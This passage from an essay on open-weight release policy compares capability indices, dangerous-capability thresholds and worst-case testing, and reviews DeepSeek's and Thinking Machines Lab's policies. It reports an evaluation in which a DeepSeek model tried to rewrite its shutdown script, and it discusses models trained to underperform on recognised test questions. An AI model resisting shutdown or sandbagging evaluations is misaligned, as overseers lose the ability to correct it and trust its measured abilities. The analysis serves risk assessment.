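| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7B | 111.8 | 103.8–115.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405B | 129.0 | 124.7–130.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 21B | 136.8 | 127.5–139.4 |
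| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 35B | 145.0 | 142.1–148.1 |
| Inkling | July 2026 | 975B | 148.7 | 145.8–150.6 |
| Inkling-Small | July 2026 | 276B | 150.2 | 147.2–151.9 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2,800B | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |

Mistral 7B came out three weeks after Falcon 180B and matched it with about 4% of the parameters. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scores 16 points higher than Llama 3.1 405B, though it has less than a tenth as many parameters. The ranking of Inkling and Inkling-Small is uncertain because their score intervals overlap.

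Within a model family, the index usually rises with size. Alibaba's six Qwen2.5-Coder models range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and their scores increase with each step in size, from 87 to 119. The index can also reflect improvements made without changing a model's size. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by giving the base model of DeepSeek-V3 further training, mostly reinforcement learning, and R1 scores 139.7, compared with 133.1 for V3.

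### How much one number can capture

An index like this works only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) provides evidence of this from the benchmark scores of about 100 existing public models. Three underlying dimensions, roughly general ability, reasoning and programming, accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. Model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned training compute into these abilities.

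Ho and colleagues, whose method is the basis of the ECI, went further and used a single dimension. They acknowledged that one number can't fully describe a model, but found that it predicted scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

The errors differed by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that developers optimize for different skills. For release decisions, this means two models with the same score can pose different risks.

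### A weighted average of chosen tests

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is simpler. The company runs every model on the same tests, multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. As of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in four categories, each worth 25%. Inkling-Small scores 10 at its default setting, and its published results show where the points come from:

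| Category | Tests and weights | Points |
|---|---|---|
| General | AA-Omniscience (15%), HLE-Diamond (10%) | 5.7 |
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (15%), AutomationBench-AA (5%), GDP.pdf (5%) | 2.6 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%), CritPt v2 (10%) | 1.0 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) | 0.3 |

About half of the total comes from AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall and how often a model invents answers. If Inkling-Small doubled its scores on both coding tests, its total would rise by only 0.3 points.

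Anyone can check this arithmetic and see which test changed a model's score. That is harder to do with the ECI. But the weights reflect Artificial Analysis' judgment of what is useful to its readers, and a regulator worried about cyberattacks would choose different weights.

### Measuring ability by the length of a task

An ECI score of 150 has no meaning apart from other models' scores. The evaluation organization METR uses a unit that is easier to interpret, the time a human expert needs for a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR measures how long skilled people take on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the model on them and fits a curve of the form

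probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the ECI formula with ln h as ability and ln t as difficulty, except that METR measures difficulty directly instead of inferring it from the scores of other models.

GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and gets mixed results on the rest.

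The two measures largely agree. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with the logarithm of METR's time horizons and found an R² of 0.85. Their formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. On the ECI scale, it implies that the horizon doubles with every four to five points. (METR's time horizons are now one of the inputs to the ECI, so the two measures are not independent.)

A limit such as "no open weights above an eight-hour horizon" would be easier to understand than an ECI limit, but time horizons depend heavily on the kind of task. METR (2026) notes that they are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. METR's current tasks also can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because the newest models fail relatively few of them. METR doesn't test every notable model, so a rule based on its published figures would miss some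 of them.

### The same score can mean different things a few months apart

Artificial Analysis gave the same Inkling and Inkling-Small weights very different scores in July and November 2026:

| Model | July | November, default effort | November, higher effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 41 | 11 | 12 |
| Inkling-Small | 40 | 10 | 13 |

The Inkling models' scores fell because Artificial Analysis had revised the index seven times since July, not because the models had become worse. The company had dropped five of the nine tests, replaced three with harder versions, and left only AA-Omniscience close to its original form. If a developer had decided in July to withhold the weights of any model that scored above 35, the rule would have covered both Inkling models then but neither in November.

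An earlier revision had a similar effect. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reports that version 4.0, released in January 2026, lowered the top score from 73 to 50.

Such revisions make sense because a test that every leading model passes can't distinguish between them. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the science test GPQA Diamond for that reason. Someone who wants to compare models over time can use a scale designed for it, such as the ECI or the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as another estimate based on item response theory.

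Even these scales shift slightly. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECI of 150.0 in the September data, but Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* later put it at 152. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year, so a two-point shift equals about seven weeks of progress. Epoch AI also warns that it may revisit the two models that set the scale.

A release rule could avoid much of this problem by naming a reference model instead of a number. "No more capable than GPT-5 on the current version" still has a clear meaning after a rescaling, but the rule works only if someone has tested the reference model on that version. On November 2, shortly after version 5.0 came out, only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery had a total score on it.

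### Defining a release by its distance from the frontier

A developer could also compare its model with the best ones available at the time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for each major open-weight model by counting the days between the release of the first public proprietary model with an equal or higher score on the Progress Index and the date the open model's weights became public.

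| Model | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-scoring open-weight model, at 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the highest-scoring proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368.

A developer could publish weights only after a proprietary model of equal ability had been available for at least 90 days. Under this rule, Moonshot, which published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, would have had to wait until November 30. The rule would not need a new threshold every few months, and it would give defenders some time to prepare using the proprietary model.

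However, the lag depends on the index. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind on the Progress Index but only 34 days behind in Epoch AI's September data, where OpenAI's o1 was the first proprietary model to match it. Llama 3.1 405B's lag falls from 71 days to 33 because its ECI of 128.97 is just above GPT-4o's 128.80, so GPT-4o doesn't count as matching it. That 0.17-point gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

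A fixed lag also allows increasingly dangerous models to be released as the frontier advances. Ninety days of hosted access, with the developer's safeguards in place, do not show that the same ability is safe to release as open weights. The relevant measure is the marginal capability that the weights would add, which a lag in general scores indicates only roughly.

### A jump in one dangerous skill

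GLM-5.3 scored 30 points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks. Artificial Analysis' index doesn't include ExploitBench, so this improvement could affect a model's index score only if it carried over to other tests. The ECI includes ExploitBench, but as one of 59 benchmarks.

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model, has an ECI of 95.6, slightly below the 96.0 of Meta's general-purpose LLaMA-7B. A developer concerned about misuse of a model's programming skills would learn little from that comparison.

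The index can help reveal such specialization. Once a model has an ECI, the formula predicts its score on every benchmark in the index. A score far above the prediction on a hacking test would be a warning, even if the overall index had hardly moved. But a developer has to run the hacking test to get this warning, and would do better to base the release decision on that test's result.

General scores are more useful when a new model improves broadly. Such a model may have gained dangerous abilities that nobody thought to test, so a large rise in its score is a reason to look for them. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, notes that Anthropic used its own version of the index in its risk evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview.

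### The best attempt and the usual one

A model's score depends on its tools and reasoning effort. For the ECI, Epoch AI uses the model's highest score on each benchmark across settings. This suits decisions about open weights because people who misuse a model can choose its settings too. Even the highest score may be too low if nobody has tried the best setting, or if someone later fine-tunes the model or gives it better tools.

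A high score can also hide unreliability. Artificial Analysis averages repeated attempts, so a score of 50% on a test could mean that a model always solves the same half of the tasks or that it solves each task half the time. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks were between these extremes.

How much reliability matters depends on the harm. Someone writing phishing emails can generate ten and send the best, so occasional failures matter little. An attacker whose first mistake would alert the defenders needs a model that works nearly every time. METR partly addresses this by also reporting an 80% time horizon. It does not report a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be sensitive to a few faulty ones.

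Low reliability is a poor reason to relax a limit on open weights, because misusers may find ways to check a model's work and can choose tasks that allow retries. Developers should measure both peak and reliable performance, but peak performance is the safer guide for a release they can't reverse.

### Testing in time, and honestly

A developer can't get a capability score until it has a model to test, but the delay can be fairly short. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks, and a developer with its own copies of the benchmarks can start testing before training ends. The ECI requires at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, which small models may lack because Epoch AI tends to prioritize testing frontier models. Under a size rule, developers would release those small models first.

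Capability scores are also easier to manipulate than parameter count, for example by training on a benchmark's questions. Artificial Analysis has responded by giving more weight to private tests, whose questions developers can't see. The ECI is more exposed to manipulation because 14 of its 59 benchmarks rely on scores reported by developers. One of these is Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

Developers currently compete for high scores, so they have little reason to lower them. A release threshold would give them one if their model scored slightly above it. They could test the model at low effort, or train it to fail on questions it recognized. Outsiders could discover this by running the weights, but only after publication. An independent evaluator would have to test the model before release, at several settings and with private questions, and try fine-tuning it to recover hidden ability.

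Even an honestly obtained score is too imprecise for a sharp cutoff. GLM-5.2's 90% interval on the ECI is 3.8 points wide, or about 100 days of frontier progress. METR likewise sees little point in distinguishing a model just below the previous best from one 10% or 20% above it. A developer could instead set a range around the threshold and test any model that scores within it more closely.

Despite these weaknesses, a general score tracks capability across model families much better than size does, and it reflects gains from better data, distillation and reinforcement learning that compute can miss. It is a good way to decide which models need close examination, including small ones that a size or compute rule would exclude. Because a model can be dangerous in one field and ordinary in the rest, a low general score is not enough to justify publishing its weights.

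## Tests of dangerous capabilities as the measure

A developer worried that people will use its model for cyberattacks can test how well the model builds them and base its release stages on the results. ExploitBench, for example, clearly separates GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2, while a size limit can't separate them and a compute limit barely can.

Such a rule needs a dangerous-capability threshold, a level of ability in a harmful field at which restrictions apply. Choosing the level and finding out whether a model has reached it are both hard.

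### What a threshold specifies

OpenAI sets its thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. The top level for cybersecurity is "Critical", as The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* explains. A model can reach it by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and building working attacks on them without human help.

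These two thresholds need different tests. The cyber threshold concerns what a model can do alone, so a developer can test this by running the model against an isolated copy of a system. The biology threshold concerns how much a model helps a person, which also depends on that person's skill and other sources of help. People can also disagree about how much help is "meaningful".

The Chinese developer DeepSeek modeled its thresholds, or "red lines", on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), describes five red lines in four risk areas. Each red line combines the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the ability that makes the harm possible. A model that stays within a red line as a monitored service could therefore cross it if released for download.

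A developer also has to decide what to do about unclear results. It can withhold a model if tests show that the model has crossed the threshold, or it can withhold the model unless tests rule this out. Ruling it out takes far more evidence. If a model fails all of n independent tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, be as high as about

3 / n

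After 20 failures the rate could still be about 15%. An attacker who can keep trying needs much less than that. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% success rate has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 tasks without a single success, and realistic tasks are expensive to build.

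### From exam questions to laboratory trials

The cheapest tests are sets of questions about a field that could be misused, such as virology. A developer can run one in hours and repeat it throughout training. A high score shows that the model knows the material, but not that anyone could act on its answers. A low score is somewhat more informative, because a model that knows little virology is unlikely to be much help with it unless the user supplies relevant documents.

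Task environments are closer to actual misuse than tests of knowledge are. The tester gives the model a computer system, tools and a goal, and software checks whether the model succeeded, as in ExploitBench. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes testing both the Inkling models' knowledge of dangerous fields and their ability to apply it in realistic settings.

Test environments suit cybersecurity well because a test system can closely resemble a real one. They suit biology less well because much of the work involves handling living cells. To find out whether a model helps with that, a researcher has to have people try the work in a laboratory.

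For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 novices into two groups in summer 2025. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use AI models. The participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks, such as growing cells, that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

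The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists over a summer, but much weaker evidence against a smaller effect. With groups of this size, and 6.6% succeeding without AI, a trial has a good chance of detecting a tripling to roughly 20% but would probably miss a doubling. For a harm as severe as an engineered outbreak, doubling even a small chance of success could matter a great deal. Detecting a doubling reliably would take about 300 people in each group.

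Such a trial is also slow. By the time the results came out in February 2026, developers had already released newer models. The delay is less of a problem for open weights, because open models trail the best closed ones by some months. A trial that uses closed models could therefore finish at about the time open models of similar ability are ready for release.

### Testing the version a misuser would build

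A hosted model runs behind its developer's filters, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in an evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12% of the time with the filters on and 40% of the time without them. A developer that tested only its hosted service would have badly underestimated how often the model does this when run without filters.

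Removing the filters is only a first step, because people can also retrain the weights. For a general score, the relevant figure was the highest that a user could reach by changing the settings, e. For a harmful field d, let f_d(W, e) be the score of a model with weights W. The relevant figure for an open release is then

max over W′ and e of f_d(W′, e)

where W′ covers every version that a misuser could afford to make from the published weights. Worst-case testing tries to estimate this maximum. A tester can try only some of the possible versions, so the result is a lower bound, and a score just under a threshold should not count as a pass.

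OpenAI carried out such a study before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified the model to estimate how capable a skilled adversary could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The modified versions did worse than o3, then a leading closed model from OpenAI, which the company had placed below its High level in both fields. Gpt-oss did not substantially extend what open-weight models could do in biology, though it might have done so slightly. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

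The comparison with o3 helps determine whether gpt-oss crossed OpenAI's threshold, but it doesn't show that a model equal to o3 would have been safe to publish, because o3 was available only as a service with safeguards. The comparison with open models comes closer to measuring what the release would add. Its result depended on which open models existed in August 2025, so a developer can't reuse it for a later release.

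### DeepSeek compares each model with its rivals

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes it in detail. DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control:

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
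|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below frontier models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | Equal to or above frontier models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin |

The safety margin is the distance between the remaining risk and the red line. At L2, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release, which favors changes to the model itself over filters around it. At every tier, it tests candidates for open release without the service's filters, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Full worst-case testing would also require trying to train away the model's own refusals, which press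 accounts of the policy do not mention.

DeepSeek grades each risk area separately because, as ChinaTechNews explains, a model that trails the frontier on average could still be among the most dangerous in one area. The grade within an area can also depend on the test used. Under DeepSeek's rules, with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as the frontier models, GLM-5.3 would have been in L3 for cyberattacks based on its CyberGym score, but in L2 at most based on its ExploitBench score.

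DeepSeek also tests for more than ability. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to do so. That tendency matters for loss of control, because the danger there comes from what the model does unprompted. A low tendency to deceive is less reassuring about misuse, because a misuser can ask the model to deceive or train it to.

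The ethics committee must approve the release of weights at L2 and above. It has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. Under the tier rules, parameter count plays no part in its decision. In 程's account, it appears only among the facts DeepSeek lists in a model card, such as architecture and context length.

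It is unclear whether the policy is in force as published. Guancha found on December 4 that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, a day after it appeared. Guancha's account of the contents relies on copies readers saved.

### Thinking Machines Lab also considers the defenders

Thinking Machines Lab published its release policy on July 31, 2026, the day after it released Inkling-Small. Release depends on whether the model is safe and whether the "ecosystem" (the organizations and tools that would have to cope with misuse) is ready for it. To assess the model, the company asks what harmful tasks it can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens when someone removes the safeguards.

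Inkling and Inkling-Small were not at the frontier, so the company mainly considered whether their weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organizations early access to Inkling, and ran a fine-tuning study to look for worst-case abilities. FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research tested for sabotage and scheming. Scale AI covered general misuse, and Handshake AI conversations with vulnerable users. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

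Readiness is harder to measure. The company describes layers of defense, such as organizations that patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and research into AI tools for defenders, but it doesn't say how much readiness would make a dangerous model safe to publish. Commey's calculation of whether defenders finish before attackers catch up would need an estimate of how quickly defenders work, and even a rough one would have to cover many organizations with very different resources.

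The policies differ in what could justify publishing a model that the developer first held back:

| | DeepSeek | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Ability in four risk areas, compared with open and frontier models | Harmful ability, accessibility, and the readiness of defenders |
| How it tests for misuse of open weights | Without the service's filters | With a fine-tuning study |
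| Who decides | An internal ethics committee, for L2 and L3 | The company, with evidence from four outside testers |
| What could permit a later release | A lower tier because rivals have advanced, or a sufficient safety margin | Better defenses or new evidence |
| Role of parameter count | An item in the model card | Absent from the questions about the model |

Under DeepSeek's rules, a model can fall from L3 to L2 because another company releases a stronger one, even if neither the model nor society's defenses have changed. Thinking Machines Lab would look for evidence that the release had become less risky. Lower risk is the better reason to proceed, but the tiers are much easier to apply because DeepSeek can work them out from test scores, and nobody has a comparable score for society's defenses.

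Size could still enter Thinking Machines Lab's assessment indirectly, through accessibility, since more people can run a small model.

Direct tests may become more important if developers learn to remove dangerous abilities selectively. Thinking Machines Lab is still studying whether choosing the training data or training a model further can reduce abilities that depend on specialized knowledge. DeepSeek lists removing a dangerous ability as one option when the remaining risk is unacceptable, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent also plan to reduce the ability of their advanced models to carry out cyberattacks. If selective removal works, two models with the same general score could differ greatly in the harm they make possible. Developers would then have to show through worst-case testing that a misuser can't cheaply restore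 what they removed.

### Small steps that add up

Both developers measure a new model's marginal capability, which is how much more it can do than the models people can already download. If the strongest open model solves 50% of the tasks on a test of attack-building and a new one solves 52%, the release adds two percentage points, even if 52% is alarming in itself. Someone who wants to attack a hospital gains little from the new model, while researchers and businesses may gain a lot.

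Measuring a model's added risk against what is already available is sometimes clearly right. One developer's policy, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), exempts a model from certain protections against theft if a more capable open-weight model is on the market. A thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model.

The difficulty is that every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the strongest open model solves 20% of the tasks and the best closed one solves 60%. Five developers then publish open models in turn, each eight points better than the last. Each can truthfully report a small marginal contribution, but together they have taken open models from 20% to 60%. If c₀ is the original score and c₁ to c_n are the scores of the successive releases, then

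(c₁ − c₀) + (c₂ − c₁) + … + (c_n − c_(n−1)) = c_n − c₀

A limit on each term in brackets places no limit on the total.

DeepSeek's L1 tier doesn't have this problem, because a model weaker than the strongest open one can't raise the maximum. It can still spread an existing ability to more people, for example by running on cheaper hardware. L2 allows the maximum to rise as far as the closed frontier, which also keeps rising.

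A developer can instead measure against a fixed date, as OpenAI does when it compares help with biological threats to the tools of 2021. The fifth model in the example would then be 40 points above the baseline. But once the fourth model is public, withholding the fifth prevents only the last eight points. A fixed baseline can therefore lead a developer to withhold a model when this would achieve very little.

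The marginal baseline estimates the direct effect of a single release, while the fixed baseline shows how much risk a series of releases has created. A developer that uses only the marginal baseline misses part of its own effect, because its release also makes the next developer's model appear to add less risk. A similar problem can arise even with a fixed threshold. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, although OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed.

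Thinking Machines Lab calls a finding that a model does not advance dangerous abilities "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or how easily it can be customized, could make existing abilities easier to misuse. DeepSeek records both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of each release to a risk. This is a sensible way to track small increases, but it will limit releases only if the committee is willing to stop them when the total reaches some level.

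### Closed models: stages of access

Developers of closed models now use dangerous-capability tests to decide who gets access and when. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, and the concern was cybersecurity.

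On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert judgment and tests from the previous few days. OpenAI slowed the model's development and release. *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

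Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says OpenAI determined that Astra presented a Critical risk. OpenAI's own wording was weaker, which matters for how the threshold works, because the company acted when it couldn't rule out the danger, without waiting for proof. By November the public could use a model called GPT-6.2 Astra, so the Critical threshold seems to have been a reason to delay and add protections, not a permanent ban.

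Safeguards can also determine when a model is released. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay could be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

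A developer can therefore qualify a closed model for the next release stage by building a better classifier. If the model is open, the developer can't rely on a classifier and has to change the model itself, wait for better defenses or accept the risk.

### How well the results track the risk

Direct tests of dangerous capabilities are more closely connected to the harm than the other available measures. Like general benchmark scores, they can still understate a model's ability, and worst-case testing only partly corrects for this.

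A safety margin can allow for the rest, but only if it is large enough. If scores on a hacking test typically rise by 15 points in the year after a model's release, as people learn to use it better, a model that is five points below the threshold at release is likely to cross it. Developers could estimate a suitable margin by retesting older open models with the latest tools. DeepSeek has published no figure for its margin, and 程 lists measuring it among the industry's unsolved problems.

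Verbal thresholds leave similar gaps. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits. This has an advantage, because experts can take account of a benchmark that has become too easy or turns out to contain errors. But an expert can also find reasons to approve a model that the company badly wants to release. A developer could still use expert judgment but make such approvals harder to justify by writing down in advance which results would count as crossing the threshold. OpenAI did not do this for GPT-2.

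Tests also miss harms that nobody thought to include. DeepSeek's four areas cover severe risks, so a model useful mainly for shopping fraud could pass at L1 in all of them. Thinking Machines Lab tested more widely, with requests in 17 languages and in text, images and audio, but no set of tests covers every harm, so a general capability score is still a useful check. DeepSeek also plans to monitor public reports about its models after release. Like OpenAI's search for misuse of GPT-2, this can improve the tests for the next model, but it doesn't let the developer withdraw the current one.

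### Whether the results arrive in time

Unlike parameter count and planned compute, test results are not available before training, and they can surprise even a developer that is looking for them. OpenAI made a public announcement within days of getting new results on Astra. By then, the model already existed and the company was preparing to release it.

Testing at this stage is late, but usually still early enough to inform the decision whether to publish weights. The developer still has the only copy, so a few more weeks of testing cost it money and weaken its market position, but it can still release or withhold the weights. The danger before release is theft or misuse inside the company, which a release rule doesn't address.

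Developers can get earlier warnings by testing during training. Guancha reports that DeepSeek plans assessments at key points in training, at deployment and at major updates. It makes sense to run quick question sets often and add task environments when the scores rise. Trials with people are too slow to repeat for every model, but one good trial can help show what a score on a quicker test means in practice.

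### Who grades the tests

A developer can influence nearly every part of a capability test, including the tasks, the effort spent on finding hidden ability and the models used for comparison. Under DeepSeek's rules, the choice between two reasonable cyber tests could move a model from L3 to L2. Even without cheating, a developer can get a convenient result by ending the search for hidden ability a little early.

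DeepSeek's answer is to separate the teams that evaluate models from those that manage releases, according to ChinaTechNews. This should help, but both teams work for the same company, and the committee above them includes management and the product team. DeepSeek has not promised to publish the full analysis behind a safety margin, so outsiders may be unable to check the most important decisions. Its earlier record gives some reason for concern. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that DeepSeek had tested an earlier model, V3.2, for safety before releasing it, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave the company a failing grade. Since then DeepSeek has written its policy and commissioned Concordia AI's evaluation, which found the shutdown problem.

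Developers can also change their own rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began revising the Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over it. Revisions can improve early thresholds, which were based on little experience, but a company that revises a threshold just as its own model approaches it has a conflict of interest.

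Outside testers reduce the problem if they have enough access and can publish their findings. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. A developer that publishes weights also risks its reputation if it understates a danger, since outsiders can repeat its tests after release.

Better measurement doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, or for whom. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that this is partly a moral judgment, which neither a developer's safety engineers nor its management should make alone. They want developers to find out what risk society would accept. Governments could set a limit by law, and some can already intervene. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, and infers that the government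 did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The inference is reasonable, but allowing a release doesn't give developers a threshold for testing the next model.
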